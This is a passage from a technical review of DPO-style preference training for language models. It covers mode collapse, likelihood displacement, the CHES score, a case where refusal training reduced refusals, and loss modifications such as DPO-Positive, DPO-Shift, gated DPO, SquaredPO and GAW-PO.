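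This is compatible with Theorem 6.5, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the end of training, while Tajwar and colleagues describe its course. But it means that a concentrated final model is weak evidence for mode-seeking during training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, arguing that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

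*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite view, attributing collapse in on-policy reinforcement learning to the reverse divergence, which reinforces the first high-reward solution that training finds. The paper considers the forward divergence the ideal remedy, but computing it would require averaging over the target, which covers about $10^{18}$ possible tours in a route-planning problem with 20 cities. The paper's method therefore matches a target only within each group of sampled answers.

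Using a forward KL penalty to keep the model near the reference is a different change, and it doesn't guarantee diversity. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves this for the case where the best strategy's reward exceeds every other's by at least $\Delta$. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the best strategy has probability $\nu$ under the reference model, then all the other strategies together have a probability of at most $\beta(1 - \nu)/\Delta$ at the optimum. With $\beta = 0.01$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\nu = 0.2$, this bound is 0.8%.

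The direction of the divergence does matter when the model can't represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which predict each token only from the one before. Across eight random base models with $\beta = 0.02$, KL-penalised training made 99.6% of outputs valid, but the average forward divergence from the target was 5.86. The bigram models closest to the target by forward divergence had an average divergence of 0.95, but only 43% of their outputs were valid. If the aim is to produce valid outputs rather than to cover every kind, it is better for a limited model to concentrate on a few kinds.

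Large language models are far more flexible than bigram models, and the evidence for them is mixed. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods that train a student model to imitate a teacher on the student's own outputs. It reports that in matched comparisons on mathematics, the reverse divergence scored 2.45 points higher on average than the forward divergence. In one of the settings, the reverse divergence also came with low entropy and much longer responses. But the survey also notes that the reverse divergence can raise entropy in some regimes, which doesn't fit a simple mode-seeking account.

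### What convergence theory adds

Proofs of convergence rates for DPO now exist, but they mostly explain the benefit of on-policy sampling. Kim, Yun and colleagues study a procedure that samples pairs from the current model, gets labels for them, minimises the DPO loss and repeats. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a model whose logits are linear in fixed features. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting model's responses cover what matters under the target. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, on-policy DPO needs on the order of $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$ labelled pairs. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting model's pairs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants, these are about $5C$ and $10{,}000C$ pairs.

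The advantage comes from better data, because each round moves the model closer to the target and makes its next responses more informative. The slower rate applies to every offline learner, including offline DPO, despite its negative gradient. The theory also counts labelled pairs rather than gradient steps, since it assumes that each round minimises the loss exactly.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It proves a better error bound for a method based on the reverse KL divergence than for preference distillation, where the model learns from a reward model's judgements of fixed pairs. According to the paper, the bound is better because the reverse-KL method needs the fixed pairs only to fit the reward model, not to train the language model.

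*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) analyses individual gradient steps on the DPO loss, with one parameter per response. In this setting, the best learning rate is inversely proportional to the slope of the sigmoid, so a fixed rate becomes too small for well-separated pairs, where the sigmoid is flatter. However, the analysis compares ways of sampling pairs and has no supervised baseline.

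Tajwar and colleagues offer no statistical guarantee either, but they conjecture that a negative gradient helps by providing a lower-variance learning signal. The example with three responses illustrates this effect for REINFORCE. If the rewards are shifted so that the worst is zero, no response gets a negative weight, and the total variance of a single-sample update is about 1.65. With centred rewards, it is about 0.33. The average update is the same in both cases, so training without negative weights would need about five times as many samples per step to be equally precise. It is harder to determine whether offline DPO has a similar advantage over supervised training, because their average updates also differ.

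## Why does the preferred response often become less likely too?

A preference loss falls as the margin grows, even if the preferred response becomes less likely. The preferred response often does become less likely, as in the AlpacaFarm run where DPO lowered the probability of both responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and defines it as occurring when training reduces both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the dataset. The same definition works for a single pair.

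The lost probability must go to other responses, and the harm depends on which ones. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as paraphrases of it. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for example because they have the opposite meaning.

### Why one would expect the opposite

Suppose that each response has its own logit, as in the four-response example. A paired step with equal weights then changes only the two logits in the pair, the preferred one by $s$ and the dispreferred one by $-s$. For small $s$, the log-probability of the preferred response changes by

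$$s\,(1 - p_w + p_l)$$

which is positive for any probabilities below 1. With $p_w = 0.25$ and $p_l = 0.05$, the change is $0.80\,s$. With $p_w = 0.98$ and $p_l = 0.01$, it is only $0.03\,s$, but it is still a rise.

The squeezing effect alone can't explain displacement, although Ren and Sutherland suspected that it could. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred response never loses probability in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, where each response is one token and the input features are fixed. In that setting, the upward push on the preferred response cancels the squeeze.

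Kim, Bai and colleagues derived a one-step DPO update that ignores shared parameters, and it leads to the same conclusion for a whole dataset. Under this update, a response becomes more likely if it wins more often than the model implies. A response that won its only comparison always meets this condition, so every step should raise its probability.

Real language models differ from this picture in two ways. A response is a sequence of tokens, and the model uses the same parameters for every token in every context.

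### Similar responses with shared text

Suppose two responses differ in only one word, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". Before the differing word, the tokens and their contexts are identical, so the two gradients cancel exactly. At the differing word, the context is still the same, so the calculation above applies and "positive" becomes more likely. After it, the tokens are the same but their contexts differ, so the gradients no longer cancel exactly.

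*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* works out what remains, using assumptions from Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug*, mainly that the shared ending is more predictable after the preferred word than after the dispreferred one. For example, if "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" and 0.6 after "negative", the upward push on its logit is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the downward push is $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If both pushes act on the same logits, the net push on "sentiment" is −0.3. If we also treat all the alternatives as one word, its logit rises by 0.3, and the log-probability of "sentiment" after "positive" falls by 0.06 per unit of step size.

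At the word where the two responses differ, the preferred response gains 0.8 if "positive" has a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.3. Fourteen later words that each lose 0.06 would outweigh this gain. The preferred response as a whole can therefore become less likely even though the word that makes it better becomes more likely.

The analysis is a simplification because a real model doesn't use exactly the same logits in the two contexts. The result also depends on the assumption about predictability, because the net push would reverse if the shared ending were more predictable after the dispreferred word.

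The paper tested these predictions by training GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. The preferred response gave the correct label and the dispreferred one gave the opposite label. The preferred response became more likely only when the answer was a single word. Its probability fell when the answer was "Positive sentiment", and fell further with the longer ending "based on my judgement". The similarity between the gradients of the two responses was negative for single words, positive for the longer answers, and higher when the responses shared more text. At the level of individual words, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical.

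This is gradient entanglement at the level of single tokens. For a whole response, what happens in a small DPO step depends on how the inner product of the two gradients compares with their squared lengths:

| Inner product | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both squared lengths | rises | falls |
| Above the preferred gradient's squared length only | falls | falls more |
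| Above the dispreferred gradient's squared length only | rises more | rises |

The inner product of the two gradients can't exceed both of their squared lengths, because the margin would then shrink. The paper reports that the dispreferred response often has the longer gradient, which explains why both responses often become less likely together. In its runs on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, DPO tended to lower the probability of both. It is also a problem if both become more likely when training is meant to stop the model from giving the dispreferred response, for instance because it is unsafe.

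Pal and colleagues had linked displacement to pairs with a small edit distance, where a few changes turn one response into the other. The theory above supports this for pairs with a long shared ending, but it predicts no fall in the preferred response's probability when the responses are single tokens or differ only in their last token.

### Displacement with single tokens

Razin and colleagues nevertheless found that the probability of the preferred response fell sharply when each response was a single token. They used prompts from the Persona dataset, each of which contains a statement that the model agrees or disagrees with in one token. They first fine-tuned each model for one epoch on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

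| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Before | Lowest | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
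| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The biggest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because Llama-3-8B mostly moved probability from "Yes" to the same word in lower case or with a leading space, which are separate tokens. The harmful falls happened when the preferred and dispreferred tokens had similar meanings, such as "No" and "Never".

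These runs used only one training pair, one-token responses and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the drop in the preferred response's probability does not require a large dataset, long responses or a small model. Razin and colleagues saw similar results when they used IPO instead of DPO, and when they used base models that had not been through the supervised stage.

Their explanation concerns the model's last layer. The network summarises the text so far in a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and its logit is the inner product of $W_z$ with $h$. Training changes both. Treating $h$ as a free parameter and following the gradient in very small steps, Razin and colleagues derive a rate of change for the preferred token, which one can rearrange as

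$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \;\propto\; (1 - p_w + p_l)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \big\langle W_w - \bar W,\; W_w - W_l \big\rangle$$

where $W_w$ and $W_l$ are the unembeddings of the two tokens and $\bar W = \sum_z p_z W_z$ is the average unembedding, weighted by probability. The first term comes from changes to the unembeddings. It has the same form as the result for independent logits and is never negative. The second term comes from changes to $h$, which moves in the direction $W_w - W_l$, and this term can be negative.

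Suppose that unembeddings differ only along one axis from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves $h$ by $-1 - (-2) = 1$, towards agreement. The logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" then change by −2, −1 and 2. If their probabilities are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, the average change is −0.75, so to first order the log-probability of "No" falls by 0.25 while that of "Yes" rises by 2.75. The loss has improved because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but the model has also become more likely to agree. In this example, displacement occurs if the average logit change is greater than the change in the preferred response's own logit.

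The direction $W_w - W_l$ reflects how the two tokens differ, and when they are similar, that difference may have little to do with what makes the preferred one right. With "Yes" and "No", the direction presumably points towards agreement, so other forms of "yes" gain probability too.

The positive result for single tokens in *A Common Pitfall* assumes frozen hidden embeddings, which removes the second term. The hidden embeddings could change in its GPT-2 experiment, but the single-token responses still behaved as the theory predicts. So whether displacement happens for single tokens depends on the unembeddings and on how probable the other tokens are.

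### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred response. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

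A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is $0.5\,\|H_w\|^2$ if $H_l$ points in the same direction as $H_w$ and is 50% longer, and $-\|H_w\|^2$ if the two sums are perpendicular.

The score resembles the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, because the gradient with respect to the unembeddings is built from hidden embeddings. The exact formula multiplies each inner product of two hidden embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive across their models and datasets, so they set them all to 1. Computing the score then takes one pass through the data and no training.

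To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained a model on each subset separately with DPO. The log-probability of the preferred responses rose on the subsets with low scores and fell on those with higher scores, with larger falls as the scores increased. The subsets followed this order without exception in every model they tried. They report similar findings on AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

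In the same test, neither edit distance nor the similarity of the two responses' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. In almost all the subsets chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more likely. So a small edit distance can produce displacement in controlled examples, but it predicts displacement poorly in ordinary preference data, where two responses may say the same thing in quite different words.

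However, the CHES score partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to the score. Pairs with high scores often did have a longer dispreferred response. Neither of the two alternative measures was the difference in length alone, so the test doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from similarity in content. Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalised version, which replaces the sums $H_w$ and $H_l$ with averages.

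### The effect of other pairs

Displacement can occur with a single pair, but more pairs can make it worse. Tajwar and colleagues varied the number of prompts in their bandit task, drawing both responses in each pair from the reference model. With few prompts, IPO made the preferred responses more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely. With more prompts, the preferred responses became less likely than under the reference model, and the freed probability went to responses outside the training data. They attribute this to the size of the dataset relative to the model's capacity.

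Kim, Bai and colleagues instead attribute the drop to similarity in meaning between responses. When they took one DPO step on a single pair, a response similar to the preferred one also became noticeably more likely. This effect is useful when it makes good answers to related prompts more likely. But if one pair's dispreferred response resembles another pair's preferred one, making the first less likely can make the second less likely too. They suggest that such effects, added up over the dataset, explain why many preferred responses became less likely when they trained on all the pairs at once.

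For single-token responses, Razin and colleagues derive exactly how training on one pair affects the response to another prompt. Suppose the preferred token for our prompt is "No", and a pair for another prompt prefers "Maybe" over "Never". If the hidden embeddings of the two prompts have a positive inner product, and "Maybe" is currently more likely than "Never" on our prompt, then training on that pair lowers the probability of "No" on our prompt. Even if the pairs don't contradict each other, the model learns to say "Maybe" more often on our prompt too, and some of that probability comes from "No".

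Similarity could also explain why Tajwar and colleagues saw the likelihoods of both responses fall with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm but move apart with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. They suggest that responses in UltraFeedback are easier to tell apart because they come from models of different ability, and that the larger model has the capacity to separate them. But the two runs differed in model, dataset and source of responses, so we can't tell which factor mattered. The CHES experiment is better evidence that similarity matters, because it used the same model on different subsets of one dataset.

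### Is the fall built into the average?

Rafailov and colleagues made a different argument in *From r to Q\** (2024), which Tajwar and colleagues summarise. It doesn't depend on gradients at all. Let $q$ be the distribution of preferred responses to a prompt. Their average log-ratio to the reference model is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

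If the reference model matches $q$ exactly, the first term is zero and the average can only fall. A developer might expect a rough match after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, since that trains the model to match their distribution.

Tajwar and colleagues object that the condition rarely holds. Usually, both responses come from the reference model, so the preferred ones are a selected half of its output and have a different distribution. Even a model fine-tuned only on preferred responses may not reproduce their distribution. They add that the preferred response often becomes less likely even when the condition fails, so there must be other causes.

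The formula shows how much the objection matters. If a dataset has a single preferred response to a prompt, $q$ puts all its probability on that response. If the response has a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, the first term is 100, so training can make the response much more likely. The argument therefore gives almost no reason to expect responses in the training data to become less likely.

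If a reliable judge picks the better of two samples from the reference model, the preferred responses follow the best-of-two distribution $q$, whose KL divergence from the reference model is $\log 2 - 1/2$, or about 0.19. No training method can then raise the log-probability of held-out preferred responses from the same source by more than 0.19 on average, so a small fall on held-out data is not surprising.

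This limit applies only if the responses are sampled from the reference distribution. On AlpacaFarm, Pref-FT raised the log-probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses, which it couldn't do on average if they were held-out samples from exactly that distribution. They may have been sampled from a more concentrated version of the model, for example at a lower temperature.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

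The clearest harmful case comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to train them to refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, they sampled two responses from each model and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose when both responses were of the same type. They then trained each model with DPO on 85% of the prompts.

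On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain this, because the training didn't reward answers to these prompts for being helpful.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" over "Never": the update pushes down one refusal and pushes up a very similar one, and probability can shift to compliant responses. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates still dropped. Refusal rates also dropped when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, which is less surprising because such pairs teach the model to prefer one way of complying over another. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model led to similar results,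 so the drop wasn't caused by how the reward model ranked refusals.

Razin and colleagues compared three ways of avoiding the problem:

- Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% had similar results, but with more than that the rates dropped again.
- Adding a supervised term on the preferred response to the DPO loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
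- Training on SORRY-Bench's own responses, which came from a variety of models and had human labels, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals.

The filter worked with a twentieth of the data, which suggests that most of the pairs were useless or harmful for this purpose. But pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest CHES scores, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit by labeling each response as a refusal or non-refusal and dropping every pair whose labels match. CHES would be more useful where no such labels exist. Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following.

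### When is displacement harmless?

Displacement can be a sign of progress when the preferred response is just the better of two mediocre samples, because the trained model may usually give something better. Suppose that each pair consists of two samples from the reference model, and that training produces a perfect imitation of best-of-eight sampling. By the best-of-N formula of Gui and colleagues, the average log-probability of the preferred responses then falls by about 1.4 and that of the dispreferred ones by about 8.4.

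*A Common Pitfall* makes a related distinction based on where the responses came from. If the preferred responses came from a much stronger model or from human experts, developers generally want the trained model to produce them, so a fall in their likelihood is a bad sign. If both responses came from a model still in training, it isn't clear that either should become more likely.

The harm from displacement also depends on how many answers are acceptable. Many replies to a request for advice are about equally good, so probability that leaves one of them can easily go to another. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign in general instruction following because DPO has worked well there. They consider almost any displacement catastrophic in mathematics, where few responses are correct, and they connect this to earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematical benchmarks.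 Their claim about mathematics is somewhat too strong, since one can write a correct solution in many ways, and a model can stop using one wording and still give the right answer.

Developers can't tell from the size of the fall alone how much the model's behavior has changed. If a 200-token response loses 10 in log-probability, it becomes about 22,000 times less likely, but the typical probability of its tokens falls by only 5%. The fall could come from small shifts toward other wordings at many tokens, or from a large drop at one token where a different choice turns a refusal into compliance. Razin and colleagues' theory doesn't give a general way to predict which responses become more likely, so developers have to sample from the trained model to find out.

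## Which remedies limit the damage, and what do they cost?

Filtering by CHES score avoids displacement by discarding pairs, while most other remedies keep the pairs and change the loss. These changes generally keep the preferred response more likely, but they usually narrow the margin between it and the dispreferred response. There is much less evidence that they produce better models.

A small DPO step makes the preferred response less likely when $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. To prevent this, a developer can raise $c_1$, lower $c_2$, or penalize tokens in the dispreferred response less when their gradients resemble $g_w$.

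### Changing the balance between the two pushes

The table shows the changes in log-probability, in units of the learning rate, for the same pair as before, with $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 4$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$.

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.50 | −2.50 | +2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.50 | −1.00 | +1.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.50 | +0.75 |

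Doubling the upward weight makes the preferred response more likely, but the margin grows more slowly. Halving the downward weight instead gives the same update at half the size, so for a single step the two remedies differ only in the effective learning rate. They differ more over a whole run because each loss changes its weights differently as training proceeds.

DPO-Positive, the loss that Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, raises $c_1$ only when it is needed. Write $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred responses to the reference model. The loss is

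$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_w - \ell_l - \lambda \max(0, -\ell_w)\big]\Big)$$

While the preferred response is at least as likely as under the reference model, the extra term is zero and the loss is plain DPO. Once it becomes less likely, the bracket becomes $(1+\lambda)\,\ell_w - \ell_l$, so $c_1$ is $1 + \lambda$ times $c_2$. This discourages displacement but doesn't rule it out. With $\lambda = 5$, the loss still falls if the preferred response's log-probability drops by 1 and the dispreferred response's drops by more than 6. The extra term takes almost no computation, since DPO already computes both log-ratios, but $\lambda$ has to be tuned.

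The other common way to raise $c_1$ is to add supervised training on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang et al., 2024) uses a loss of this kind. The supervised term adds a constant $\alpha/|y_w|$ to $c_1$, whatever the margin. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 100-token response, it adds only 0.01 to a starting weight of 0.05. But DPO's weight falls to 0.001 by the time the margin has grown by 46, and the supervised term is then ten times as strong. Late in training, on pairs that the model already separates well, the loss is therefore close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues used such a term to prevent the drop in refusals.

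Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, lower $c_2$ instead. They multiply the dispreferred log-ratio by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_w - f\,\ell_l]\big)$$

This gives $c_2 = f c_1$ throughout training. The developer can keep $f$ constant, or raise or lower it linearly over the run. A constant $f$ gives the same balance as DPO-Positive with $\lambda = 1/f - 1$, but it also applies when the preferred response is above its reference probability.

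Their theorem compares one step of this loss with one step of DPO from the same parameters. The preferred response's log-probability ends higher by an amount proportional to

$$(1 - f)\; g_w \cdot g_l$$

and a smoothed measure of how often the model ranks pairs correctly changes in proportion to

$$(1 - f)\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

These are the negative gradient's contributions to the preferred response and to the margin, with the signs reversed. The result is exact for the first step, when both losses have the same sigmoid weight.

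Yang and colleagues measured the two quantities on the UltraFeedback test set, using a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters after supervised fine-tuning. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of pairs, so a weaker downward push would help the preferred response in most cases but hurt it in more than a quarter. The second expression was negative for 81.7% of pairs. The averages they report suggest that, in the first step, a weaker push gives up about 4.4 units of margin for each unit of log-probability that the preferred response keeps, though a few pairs with very large gradients may dominate those averages. The paper recommends an $f$ close to 1.

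In the paper's own tests on Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B, models trained this way could outperform models trained with DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by another model. They also won more direct comparisons. A paper on a rival method found less benefit.

### Weakening the push only for unlikely responses

A constant $f$ weakens the push against every dispreferred response, including those the model still often produces. Squeezing is worst for responses that are already unlikely, so *Gradient-Gated DPO* replaces the constant with a gate that depends on the response's current probability:

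$$g = \sigma\big(k\,(s - \tau)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_w - g\,\ell_l]\big)$$

In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the dispreferred response, with $\tau = 0.10$ and $k = 50$. The gate is 0.99 when $s$ is 0.2, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and 0.08 when $s$ is 0.05. A second version sets $s$ to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities and $\tau$ to 0.005, so a few very unlikely tokens are enough to lower the gate. Both versions compute one gate for the whole response and treat it as a constant when differentiating.

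Unlike the weight in NPO, the gate is low from the first step if the response was unlikely to begin with. (A developer could also avoid such responses by sampling fresh ones from the model.)

The paper compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a small model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes relative to the model before preference training. "Supervised on both" is Ren and Sutherland's remedy. Cal-DPO adds a term that ties the implicit reward to a fixed target.

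| Method | Margin | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised on both, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO, whole response | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

All the methods that protected the preferred response had a margin of less than 9, compared with 14.45 for DPO. Supervised training on both responses also narrowed the margin but didn't help the preferred response, so a narrow margin wasn't enough on its own. The gate did better than IPO at the same margin, but on preferred responses its advantage over Cal-DPO was only 0.1 to 0.3. DPO-Shift barely differed from DPO. An $f$ close to 1 would explain that, because it hardly changes the balance between the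 two pushes.

The gate weakens the downward push relative to the upward one, but it can still leave the downward push stronger than under DPO, because it also shrinks the difference inside the sigmoid and so keeps the weight on the whole pair large. If $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred response is at its reference probability and the dispreferred one's log-probability is 50 below its reference value, DPO's sigmoid is 0.007. The 10th-percentile gate never falls below 0.44, and at that value the sigmoid is 0.10. The upward push on the preferred response is then 15 times as strong as under DPO, and the downward push on the dispreferred one is 6.6 times as strong. So some of the benefit to the preferred response probably comes from a stronger upward push rather than from milder suppression. The whole-response gate can fall to 0.007, which would halve the downward push compared with DPO.

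Gating adds little computation because the token probabilities are already available, but its threshold doesn't transfer well. With $\tau$ set to 0.03 and supervised training on both responses, the whole-response gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the preferred responses lost 5.42. The paper reports that gating reduced squeezing in four models, including two with 7 billion parameters, and that judges favoured the gated models' answers.

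### Changing the penalty for drift

The remedies so far alter the DPO loss directly. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, go back to the training goal from which the loss derives. They replace its KL penalty with a more general one,

$$D_f = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

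which is the KL divergence when $f(t) = t \log t$. With $t_w$ and $t_l$ for the two probability ratios, the same algebra as before gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big)$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t) = \log t + 1$, the $+1$ terms cancel, and the loss is DPO again. Earlier work had assumed that $f$ must be convex. Pipano and colleagues show that, if the slope of $f$ has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation only requires that limit to be minus infinity.

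They then prove that the same loss also follows from a different objective, which penalises drift only on responses in the dataset. Suppose some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it. The model can then move probability to that response without losing reward or incurring a penalty. Only the penalty keeps the dataset responses likely, and it is smallest where $f$ has its minimum. If that minimum is at $t = c$, with $c$ at most 1, no optimal solution gives either response in the pair more than $c$ times its reference probability.

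For the KL divergence, $c = 1/e$, so both responses end with at most 37% of their reference probability. $f$ avoids this only if its minimum is at 1 or above, and the paper calls such functions displacement-resistant. It presents this condition as necessary for preventing displacement, but the theorem doesn't show that it is sufficient. If the minimum is at exactly 1, the theorem rules out a rise above the reference probability but still allows a fall. The theorem also describes optimal solutions of a hypothetical goal, not the path of training. A drop to 37% is a loss of only 1 in log-probability, whereas the small Pythia model lost almost 12.

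The recommended loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1. It replaces DPO's log-ratio $\log t$ with $(\log t)/t$, so a response whose log-probability has dropped by 3 contributes about −60, the same as a drop of 60 under DPO. SquaredPO therefore heavily penalizes a drop in the preferred response's probability, and its push against the dispreferred response fades after a small drop.

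However, $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t = e$, so once the preferred response is more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, the loss pushes its probability back down. In a 200-token response, the typical token's probability can rise by only 0.5% before reaching that limit. The limit matters little if both responses are the model's own samples, but it could prevent the model from learning to write preferred responses that come from a much stronger model.

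Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the TL;DR summaries for four epochs. They report less displacement than with DPO and more resistance to overtraining. They describe performance on general benchmarks as competitive, so they claim stability more than a gain in quality.

### Protecting some of the tokens

A bad answer usually contains a lot of acceptable text, and DPO pushes all of it down. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, give each token $t$ of the dispreferred response its own weight $w_t$:

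$$\ell_l \;\to\; \sum_t w_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\right]$$

They compute the weights before training. For every token, they take the gradient of its log-probability and its inner product with two other directions. One comes from the preferred response in the same pair, and the other is an average over all preferred responses in the dataset. The larger of the two inner products is the token's score $s_t$. A high score means that pushing the token down would also push down something the model is supposed to learn, so the weight decreases with the score:

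$$w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

In one example, a dispreferred answer classifies chemical compounds. The weight on "acid" is low where the word is correct and high where it is wrong. A method that only compared the words in the two answers could not make that distinction.

The fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The average weight in the experiments was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the total push against the response as well as redistributing it across tokens. To separate these two effects, Dutulescu and colleagues trained one control with a weight of 0.489 on every token, which is DPO-Shift with a constant $f$ of 0.489, and another with random weights.

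All the runs started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and used about 209,000 preference pairs. The scores are for runs with $\beta = 0.002$, averaged over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering.

| Weights on dispreferred tokens | Average score | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| Uniform, 0.489 | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, 0 to 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

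With this $\beta$, the model trained with plain DPO lost almost all its ability on the benchmarks. Halving the downward push prevented this, and the model scored well above the starting checkpoint's 39.86. This result supports a weaker push better than DPO-Shift's results on the small Pythia model do, but the experiment used a much smaller $f$ than Yang and colleagues recommend.

Choosing the tokens added another 2.09 points to the average. More than half of that gain came from HumanEval+, while the mathematics scores hardly changed. The HumanEval+ score also fell to 63.01 in a variant that still used gradients to choose the tokens but replaced the average preferred direction with two cluster averages. Choosing tokens may therefore help less broadly than the average suggests.

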